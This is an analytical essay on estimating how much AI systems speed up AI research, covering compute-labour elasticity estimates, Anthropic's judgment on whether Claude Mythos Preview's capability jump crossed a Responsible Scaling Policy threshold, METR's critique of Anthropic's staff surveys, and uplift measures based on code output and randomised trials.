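Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with only 27 yearly observations, 11 of them from DeepMind. They took pay data from DeepMind's financial statements up to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the cloud rental rate of the chips each company was probably using by the chips' speed.

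If the ratio of wages to compute prices doubles and a company responds by doubling its compute per employee, the elasticity is 1 and the shares of its spending that go to wages and compute stay the same. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of 2.58 means that each doubling of the price ratio was associated with a sixfold rise in compute per employee.

Their other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, which can turn an elasticity above 1 into one below 1, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute and that a company's compute per researcher rises a hundredfold. The elasticity is ln(100)/ln(10) = 2. Now suppose that the largest training runs grow 300-fold over the same period and that useful experiments have to grow in proportion. Each experiment then becomes 30 times as expensive relative to a researcher, and the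 number of experiments per researcher falls to a third. The elasticity is now ln(3)/ln(30), or about 0.3. The company spends heavily on compute in both calculations, but in the second it does so because the experiments it needs have become more expensive.

Whether to measure experiment input as raw compute or as the number of near-frontier experiments depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. Raw compute is the right measure if researchers can keep working at a fixed scale, or learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the frontier. If a test always needs, say, 1% of the largest model's compute, the right measure is the number of near-frontier experiments. Some innovations, such as the transformer, have benefits that grow with scale, which gives some reason to think that large tests are hard to avoid.

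Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, −0.10, provides little evidence about this. They set research compute at a third of training compute and then controlled for training compute, so the same series appears on both sides of the regression, multiplied by three on one of them. After cancelling, the regression measures only how headcount moved with wages, chip prices and the size of training runs. It fits 98% of the variation but contains no information about how many experiments anyone ran. The ratio of research to training compute is also unlikely to have been constant, since OpenAI's R&D spending rose in 2025 while its main training run shrank.

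The baseline estimate is less certain than its standard error of 0.34 suggests. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the baseline, and close enough to 1 that fixed weights would be a good approximation. They also point out that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

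### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, argues against a strict compute bottleneck. Economists' estimates for other industries imply that unlimited labour on fixed compute would speed up research by between twofold and a hundredfold. Davidson thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible. Unlike workers in a washing-machine factory, who lack most of these options, abundant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the process.

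Davidson also doubts that the economic estimates apply. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also mostly cover short periods, before firms have reorganised around the newly plentiful input. Over longer periods the measured elasticity is closer to 1. His best guess for the elasticity in AI research is between about 0.83 and 1.

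He also argues that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. This argument works if researchers are content to study models of constant capability, but not if they need experiments near the size of the latest models, because better algorithms don't change how many of those fit on the same chips.

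In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt argued that compute and human labour are not strong complements in AI research. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human labour had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, the shortage of labour should have made more chips nearly worthless, and laboratories should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but neither has happened.

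Whitfill replied that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so its quantity should have grown faster under anything short of perfect complementarity. What matters is how strongly quantities respond to prices, which he and Wu went on to estimate. His reply is a fair correction to the argument about quantities, but it does not answer the one about budgets. With OpenAI's growth rates and an elasticity of 0.5, compute's share of research spending would have fallen from two-thirds to about one-third in three years. The shares for 2025 show no sign of such a fall. A 2024 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves about two-thirds for compute and other costs. The comparison is rough because the companies and their accounts differ, but it counts against strong complementarity between people and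 raw compute.

Davidson accepted most of Greenblatt's objection but thought the version with near-frontier experiments still held. The number of such experiments has not grown by many orders of magnitude, and companies have to spend more on compute every year just to keep it constant. He had argued in the note that the number had fallen without slowing progress. A commenter answered that a company that spends a hundred times more on each model can also spend a hundred times more on its experiments, and still run 500 of them at a thousandth of full size. OpenAI's 2024 budget supports the commenter, at least for recent years, because final runs took about a tenth of R&D compute spending, which leaves plenty of room for large experiments.

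Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but employees who think ten times slower and are no better than OpenAI's average. It would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of faster and better researchers to run out at exactly the level of today's staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one, because experiments might be abundant in that company and scarce in real laboratories. Researchers at real laboratories do constantly ask for more compute.

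### Researcher uplift under strong complements

The elasticity also changes how much uplift an analyst infers. Suppose that over some period a laboratory's researchers double, its experiment compute triples, and its software progress implies that research effort quadrupled. Labour initially has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. The table gives the uplift that AI must have supplied in two cases. In the first, all experiment compute counts. In the second, only near-frontier experiments count, and their number has grown only 1.5-fold because the largest training runs have doubled in size.

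| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift if all experiment compute counts | Uplift if only near-frontier experiments count |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's baseline) | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 (fixed weights) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | No uplift is enough |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | No uplift is enough |

If all compute counts, the elasticity matters little unless it is very low, because compute has grown nearly as much as the effort to be explained. It matters a great deal if only near-frontier experiments count. At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory that ran 1.5 times as many of these experiments could raise effort only 3.3-fold, even with infinitely productive researchers. An analyst who saw effort quadruple would have to conclude that the elasticity was higher, that the laboratory had more useful experiments than it seemed, or that the measure of progress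 was wrong.

Strong complementarity can also make a large uplift look small. In the laboratory with 1.5 times as many near-frontier experiments and an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold uplift multiplies research effort by only 1.76, compared with 3.5 under fixed weights. An analyst who wrongly assumed fixed weights would infer an uplift of 2.8 instead of 10.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure the elasticity by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, but recognise that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. With an elasticity of 1 and the weights above, doubling researchers multiplies effort by 1.46 and doubling compute multiplies it by 1.37. The product of these factors is 2, the same as the effect of doubling both. With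 an elasticity of 0.3, the separate factors are only 1.28 and 1.21, and their product is 1.55.

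## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in capability and the dispute over its cause

Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the company's usual trend, so in April 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its own AI had begun to drive its progress. It concluded that people had made the advances behind the jump. Outsiders could not check this because they lacked the figures on researchers, experiments and training runs.

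### A doubling that AI must plausibly explain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. A model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost or, in the July 2026 version, by causing a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

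For that, capabilities must improve at twice the baseline rate, or Anthropic must expect them to. They must outpace both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more compute or general productivity, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

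Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years into one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow roughly 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, software has to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of software progress. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, AI would have to multiply researchers' output about sevenfold if λ = 1, and about 54-fold if λ = 0.5. Anthropic's estimate is within this range. It thinks doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the fourfold gain staff reported with Mythos Preview, or roughly 40-fold.

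Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that readers could have taken an earlier version of the policy to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. That would be a much lower threshold. The company ruled out this reading in a revision on 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview. Under the productivity reading, the staff's estimate would have put the model over the threshold.

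The condition about AI's role serves as an informal adjustment for other inputs. If training compute grew 27-fold instead of threefold, the result would also be 81-fold growth, even if software progress didn't speed up. Anthropic explains in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, that it included the condition because headcount, tooling and compute all affect the overall pace, and any of them could trigger a threshold based only on pace. Unlike an analyst using the uplift formula, Anthropic doesn't have to measure these inputs, only to consider them and judge whether AI remains a plausible cause. It also has to account for training compute, because the policy is about capability rather than algorithmic efficiency.

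A large AI share in any real acceleration is easy to call plausible, because the returns to research and the weight on labour are so uncertain that arithmetic alone could hardly rule it out. So in practice the decision depends on direct evidence of who did the work.

Anthropic also uses the overall rate of progress as a screening test, reasoning that if progress has not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated it. The test is valid for the threshold as written, but a constant rate of progress does not rule out a large contribution from AI. In the hypothetical laboratory where hiring slowed, AI multiplied researchers' output 4.6-fold in three years while the rate of progress stayed constant.

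### The slope ratio

Anthropic measures capability with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that set a new high score. It fitted one straight line up to a chosen model and another from that model onwards, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the break point and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the 67.4 figure depends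 almost entirely on one new model.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and published a simpler comparison. A single line through the scores of Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which puts it about five months ahead of the earlier pace. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, less than one month ahead. Opus 4.7 does not affect the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so did not set a new high.

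The ratio of actual to expected gain is very sensitive to release dates. On the line of 13.6 points a year, two months of normal progress after Opus 4.6 would have added 2.3 points. Mythos Preview gained about 8.1, or 3.6 times as much. If Anthropic had announced the same model in June, the ratio would have been 1.8. The model's lead over the line is less sensitive to timing, but it would also have shrunk, from 5.8 points to 3.5.

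The score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level. In a later refit, Anthropic put Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the old line is exactly right, the bottom of the interval is still 3 points above it. But Anthropic gets its intervals by refitting the index on random subsets containing 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily, so for a simple average the method gives intervals about half as wide as they should be. If the same holds for the AECI, the bottom of a corrected interval would be almost on the line.

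The choice of benchmarks also matters. Anthropic checked the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" across the changes it tried. The safest reading is probably that Mythos Preview was above trend by an amount nobody can estimate precisely. Ho and colleagues' simulations also showed that this kind of fit often detects breaks that are not there.

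### What Anthropic learned from interviews

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its rate of progress. The one it considers most direct comes from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said that the weaker models available at the time had not helped them significantly.

Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic withheld the details of the advances as commercially sensitive research. It acknowledged that its most direct evidence was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, though it gave external reviewers more detail. METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before release, but the card contains no conclusion from either on whether people or AI were responsible for the advances.

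Even with full access, interviews would cover only the gains that Anthropic could trace to particular people. If AI saved a few hours on each of a thousand experiments, the total could be large, but researchers might not remember it as significant help. They may also prefer to take the credit for their best ideas. But developers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up, so researchers who recall little help from AI are perhaps more believable than those who recall a lot.

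Anthropic also argues that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the trend is not evidence about what Mythos Preview itself can do for research. This is true, but it would not be reassuring if AI had caused the bend, because the earlier models would then already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company notes that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

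The remaining reason is that research doesn't speed up as much as individual researchers' work does, because experiments still need compute. Anthropic didn't publish its estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, but its other figures imply one. If a fortyfold uplift in output would double the pace of progress, and the relation is a power law, then a fourfold uplift raises the pace by only about 30%.

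### A bigger model, or catching up

Factors other than AI assistance and human research could also explain the jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers an unusually large training run, catching up with competitors, and chance, and thinks some mixture of these is most likely.

The evidence for a large training run is that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests to Todd that it is about five times larger. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. If AECI points are about the same size as Epoch's, 2.4 times as much compute as the old trend implied would explain the whole 5.8-point lead, and five times as much would add about 10 points. Price is weak evidence of size, though, because a company short of chips may charge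 more for any model. Greenblatt guessed that the training run took about 10^27 operations, which is close to the long-run trend for the industry's largest models but could still have been a big departure for Anthropic.

Opus 4.7 also gives some support to the view that Mythos Preview's lead came from its size, as Zvi Mowshowitz infers in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. If Anthropic had found methods that improve models of every size, it would presumably have used them in Opus 4.7, yet that model was almost on the old trend line. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in training to benefit from the new methods, or the methods may work better in larger models, as the transformer did. In the second case, the research and the extra compute both deserve credit, and there is no simple way to divide it between them.

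It is also plausible that Anthropic was catching up with the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists Opus 4.6 at 156 on the public index and a model OpenAI released in March 2026 at 160. Todd cites an outside conversion of Anthropic's figures that puts Mythos Preview at about 161, which is probably a little too high. So Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's. Todd treats this as a disagreement between two indices that contain different benchmarks. A commenter on the essay points out that the conversion uses Anthropic's own data, so most of the difference comes from the models chosen for comparison.

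Describing the jump as catching up doesn't explain its cause, because a company can close a gap by hiring, buying chips, or learning what has worked elsewhere. In the last case, as with Stockfish's neural network, the uplift formula could wrongly count gains from outside ideas as help from AI.

Todd also suggests that models may be acquiring general skills in planning and correcting their own mistakes, which would help them with long tasks of every kind. Progress on benchmarks full of such tasks would then keep accelerating even if Anthropic's research methods didn't change and research effort grew as before. Anthropic's index may contain more of these benchmarks than Epoch's.

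### How much help AI would have had to give

AI could explain the bend by itself only if the uplift were large. Suppose, as in the policy's example, that software normally accounts for half of capability growth, and that training compute kept its usual pace. Software progress would then have to speed up 2.7-fold to multiply overall progress by 1.86, and 7.6-fold to multiply it by 4.3. With λ = 1 and a weight of 0.55 on labour, researchers' output would have had to rise about sixfold in the first case and fortyfold in the second. In February, Anthropic's staff estimated the gain from Opus 4.6 at about twofold.

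These figures set too harsh a test because they assume that Anthropic did all the extra work in the two months between releases. Companies develop models in parallel, and research for Mythos Preview must have begun well before Opus 4.6's release. If the extra 5.8 points built up over a year, overall progress that year was only 1.4 times its usual rate, and a threefold uplift would have been enough. That is still more than staff reported for Opus 4.6, and the models they used for most of that year were weaker. Todd also concludes that the available assistance was too weak to explain the jump. AI could easily have supplied part of it.

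More data would help to separate the explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large training run | Smaller models stay near the old line, and each further jump needs another large increase in compute | Training compute for each Claude model |
| Catching up | Anthropic's progress slows to the industry's pace once it reaches the front | Scores for all companies on the same benchmarks |
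| Chance | The next frontier models fall back towards the old line | More frontier models, and harder benchmarks |
| AI assistance | Progress stays above what staff and compute can explain, and the gap widens as AI improves | Growth in research staff and experiment compute, with records of what AI did |

Later scores cannot settle the cause of the jump without the input data. Mythos 5, the next frontier model, scored about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic interprets this as a one-off upward shift, not a compounding acceleration. That the shift lasted makes chance a less likely explanation, and a permanent move to larger models would produce the same pattern. But AI assistance can also produce a one-off shift. In the hypothetical laboratory, a one-time doubling of researchers' output produced a lead of about five months, the same size as Mythos Preview's, though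 it took years to build up.

### The earlier break with reasoning models

AI progress had already accelerated once before, probably with little help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with 50% success. Epoch built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

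Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then refitted each curve to only the earlier data and tested how well it predicted the next six months. For three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the evidence for a speedup is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Epoch also repeated the analysis with scores interpolated between releases, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

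WeirdML showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The other measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

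Within a few months, companies began to use more compute each time a model answered a question and did far more reinforcement learning, and their models started to write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch cannot separate the effects of these changes, but all three put compute to uses that had previously received little of it.

A new use for compute can speed up capability growth even when total compute grows no faster than before. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it tenfold while adding only 9% to the total. If capability depends on the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, progress will be fast while such increases add little to total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, another tenfold increase would make the total 5.5 times larger, so that pace would be much harder to sustain. An analyst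 who tracks only total compute would see capability rise much faster than inputs during the early increases and might attribute the difference to AI labour.

The adjustment leaves out compute used to answer questions, which is even easier to miss because it is neither training compute nor experiment compute. If longer reasoning raises a model's score on Epoch's index by 10 points, the slope of 6.5 makes that look like a 4.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Part of the gain is real software progress, because people had to invent reasoning models, but the rest depends on how much compute the user devotes to each answer.

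The acceleration with reasoning models would have met Anthropic's threshold for speed, since progress at least doubled for well over a year, but not its condition on AI's role, because the AI systems of 2024 could do very little research. The faster pace now counts as progress made without much help from AI, so a future acceleration has to double that pace rather than the slower one before it. Anthropic's line for its own models starts with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, so most of it already covers the faster period.

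### METR's review of the February evidence

In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's earlier evidence on automated research. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, relying partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR found that the survey was of little use as evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also miscounted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

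METR's other main objection was that the report overlooked how AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A survey about whether AI can replace a researcher misses most of this speedup. An assistant that can't replace anyone may still double everyone's output, and any such gain would show up as researcher uplift long before any jobs disappeared.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the February report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. After Anthropic proposed changes to the report, METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

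The April case for Mythos Preview was better on one of these points, because Anthropic explicitly considered whether the model could accelerate research dramatically without replacing researchers. It judged this unlikely, because so much talent and compute already goes into improving AI that narrow skills would have to be extraordinary to double the pace. But its staff survey was again small, with 18 respondents. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time.

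## Direct measures of AI's labour at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic surveyed its staff to try to measure researcher uplift directly, instead of inferring it from progress that other inputs don't explain. A direct measure gives the level of uplift, not just its growth, and doesn't require knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing or what the return to research is. But uplift is hard to measure even from inside a company, because AI changes which tasks people do as well as how long they take. An analyst still needs labour's weight in research effort to work out how much the uplift speeds up research.

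### Eight times as much code

Kwa's note of July 2026 starts from a figure that Anthropic published. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. (To merge code is to add it to the shared, working version.) That doesn't amount to eight times as much research, since researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to colleagues. Kwa assumes that they spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of what people Kwa asked found reasonable, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. A Cobb-Douglas function, applied here to code and other work, then gives:

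U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI.

Once the increase in code is known, the choice of function hardly changes the answer, because researchers choose how to divide their time. This may seem surprising, since if code and other work are strong complements, eight times as much code is of little use without more ideas to test.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
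|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers move most of their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the old coding hours, they must be coding about 23 times faster, and the hours this frees make them 2.75 times as productive. With an elasticity of 2, extra code is so useful that they spend 83% of their time coding, and a speed-up of 4.8 is enough to produce the same amount. Uplift is nearly the same in both cases because extra code is worth less in the case where coding has sped up more.

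That it comes out quite so close is partly luck. For an elasticity σ near 1, the proportional change in U is about:

β(1−β) · [½(ln M)² − ln M] · (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If code had increased twentyfold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 at an elasticity of 2. Kwa's extrapolation puts output above tenfold by the end of June, so the estimate will become less robust as code output grows.

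The volume of code is still more informative than the speed of coding. If an analyst knew only that each hour of coding had become eight times as productive, they would estimate an uplift of 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 at an elasticity of 2. The volume narrows this range because it reflects how much extra code researchers thought worth writing.

The table also suggests a lower limit on the elasticity. If code and other work were perfect complements, code output could not have more than doubled, however fast coding became. Kwa thinks coding is less than 23 times faster and that Anthropic's contributors spend more than 17% of their time on it, which puts the elasticity above 0.5. This elasticity is between tasks within a researcher's job. It has no bearing on how well researchers can replace compute, which is the elasticity Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate.

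The share of time spent coding affects the estimated uplift far more than the elasticity does. If coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9, and if it took 70%, the uplift is 4.3. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but keeps it at 50% throughout, so the table's narrow range understates how uncertain the estimate is.

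### Why a line of code may count for less

Three things could make the eightfold increase worth less than it appears.

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that a large experiment depends on. Kwa models this by setting the speed-up on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, producing eight times the code requires speed-ups of about 23 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, and uplift falls to about 2.5. Uplift stays between 2.3 and 2.7 for any low-stakes share from 30% to 90%.

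AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines (95% interval) on tasks they did with AI as on tasks they did without it. Kwa uses a rough central value of 1.83, which reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and, in the model with two kinds of code, uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Kwa doubts that wordiness now inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of it. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. By the simple formula, uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.8 in those six months, or 1.8-fold. If wordiness stayed constant over that period, correcting for it by halving every code figure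 would lower both levels of uplift but leave the 1.8 unchanged, just as a constant bias in algorithmic efficiency cancels out of the residual.

The hardest problem is code that works but has little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as making a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI might make such work more than 20 times faster, but the work might be only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. If half of Anthropic's code in 2026 was worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the eightfold increase in code would be equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase, and uplift would be 2.1. If the code was also 1.83 times as long as it needed to be, uplift would be about 1.55. These adjustments probably go too far, because the model already gives extra code less value as researchers write more of it. However, the model assumes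 that researchers write code only when that is the best use of their time, which may not hold because coding with AI can be fun.

The estimate may also be too low, because Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

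### From uplift to research speed

To convert uplift into research speed, Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents:

research speed = U^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs are expressed as multiples of their starting values. If experiment compute stays fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's threshold of about 3.5 for doubling research speed is 2^(1/0.55).

The exponents are Greenblatt's own guess. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute "somewhat plausible", along with the reverse. With a labour exponent of 0.7, an uplift of 2.8 doubles the speed of research. With 0.3, the same uplift raises the speed by only 37%, and doubling it requires a tenfold uplift. AI companies' spending shares mostly suggest a low labour exponent. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI implies 0.33, at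 which an uplift of 2.8 raises the speed by 41% and doubling it requires an uplift of about 8. Greenblatt also limits the formula to increases of less than about thirtyfold, since compute could become a much tighter bottleneck beyond that.

Speed here means research effort at a given moment, so the conversion leaves out both crowding and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Leaving out crowding is easier to defend for faster researchers than for extra ones, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't repeat a colleague's experiment. Greenblatt similarly distinguishes "serial" acceleration, in which everyone works X times faster, from "parallel" acceleration, in which the company has X times as many people, and the serial kind is worth much more. AI agents may be closer to the parallel kind when a researcher runs several at once, in which case counting them as faster researchers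 overestimates uplift.

Research speed also differs from the speed of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which AI assistance does not directly speed up. Doubling the overall speed of AI progress therefore requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast (⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2), which takes an uplift of about 5.3. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a required uplift of around 8.

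Anthropic's figure for the uplift is about 40, which by Greenblatt's formula would make AI progress more than five times as fast, not twice as fast. For Anthropic to be right in the same framework, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, just below the range that Greenblatt finds plausible. Given the spending data, that value isn't absurd. Greenblatt also suggests that the survey behind the estimate may have mostly captured general impressions, in which case a 40 on its scale need not mean that people work 40 times faster.

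The conversion isolates what AI adds, so its result can be modest even when total research effort is growing very fast. Suppose that experiment compute grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5. Kwa calculates that together these would multiply research effort by 5.1, although AI assistance alone would have only just doubled it.

### Randomised experiments

An experiment could in principle measure uplift without any of these assumptions. METR's early-2025 trial randomised whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, put the resulting slowdown at 20%. The developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, so on the simplest reading they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.4.

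The result may not hold for other developers, even those using the same tools. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, models what repeated trials might find if the effects of AI vary as much as those of treatments in medicine and economics. It estimates a 66–79% probability of a slowdown and concludes that the trial was compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns.

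METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but now considers the data unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so Becker and colleagues think the trial underestimates the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Some participants told METR they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited AI.

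A smaller experiment in November 2026 avoided several of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave everyone the same task, so nobody could pick work that suited AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training, run as fast as possible. Each person was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

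The 1.8 is Fable 5's uplift over Opus 4.6, so the total uplift from Fable 5 is 1.8 times whatever Opus 4.6 already provided. The total is 3.6 if Opus 4.6 provided the twofold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in February, and 2.2 if it provided only 1.2. The comparison is still well suited to checking a residual, because the uplift formula also gives growth in U rather than its level. The 1.8 is very close to the growth in uplift that Kwa's code figures imply for the first half of 2026.

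The agreement may be a coincidence. METR calls the study a pilot, and it covers a single task in which progress can be measured by timing a script. Most research has no such clear measure. The speed-up may also depend on where the measurement stops. If the easy improvements come early and later ones take hours each, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same final result in much less time. The task was also almost pure engineering, whereas Kwa assumed that AI does not help with half of a researcher's job.

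### What people report about their own work

Surveys are much cheaper than experiments, and they can cover the whole of a person's job. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median answers were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

The survey asked separately about value and speed because the two can differ a lot. METR defines speed as the difference in how long tasks take, and value as what a worker's team or managers would find valuable. Suppose a researcher runs ten experiments in a ten-hour day without AI. With AI, each experiment takes half as long, so she runs 16 in eight hours and spends the other two hours building two dashboards. Each dashboard would have taken 20 hours by hand and is worth as much as three experiments.

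| Measure of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the tasks she used to do | 1 hour per experiment, now half an hour | 2.0× |
| On the tasks she does now | 56 hours by hand, now 10 hours | 5.6× |
| In the value of her work | Worth 10 experiments, now worth 22 | 2.2× |

She could truthfully say that AI makes her more than five times as fast, but only the 2.2 belongs in the research production function, because she would never have built the dashboards without AI.

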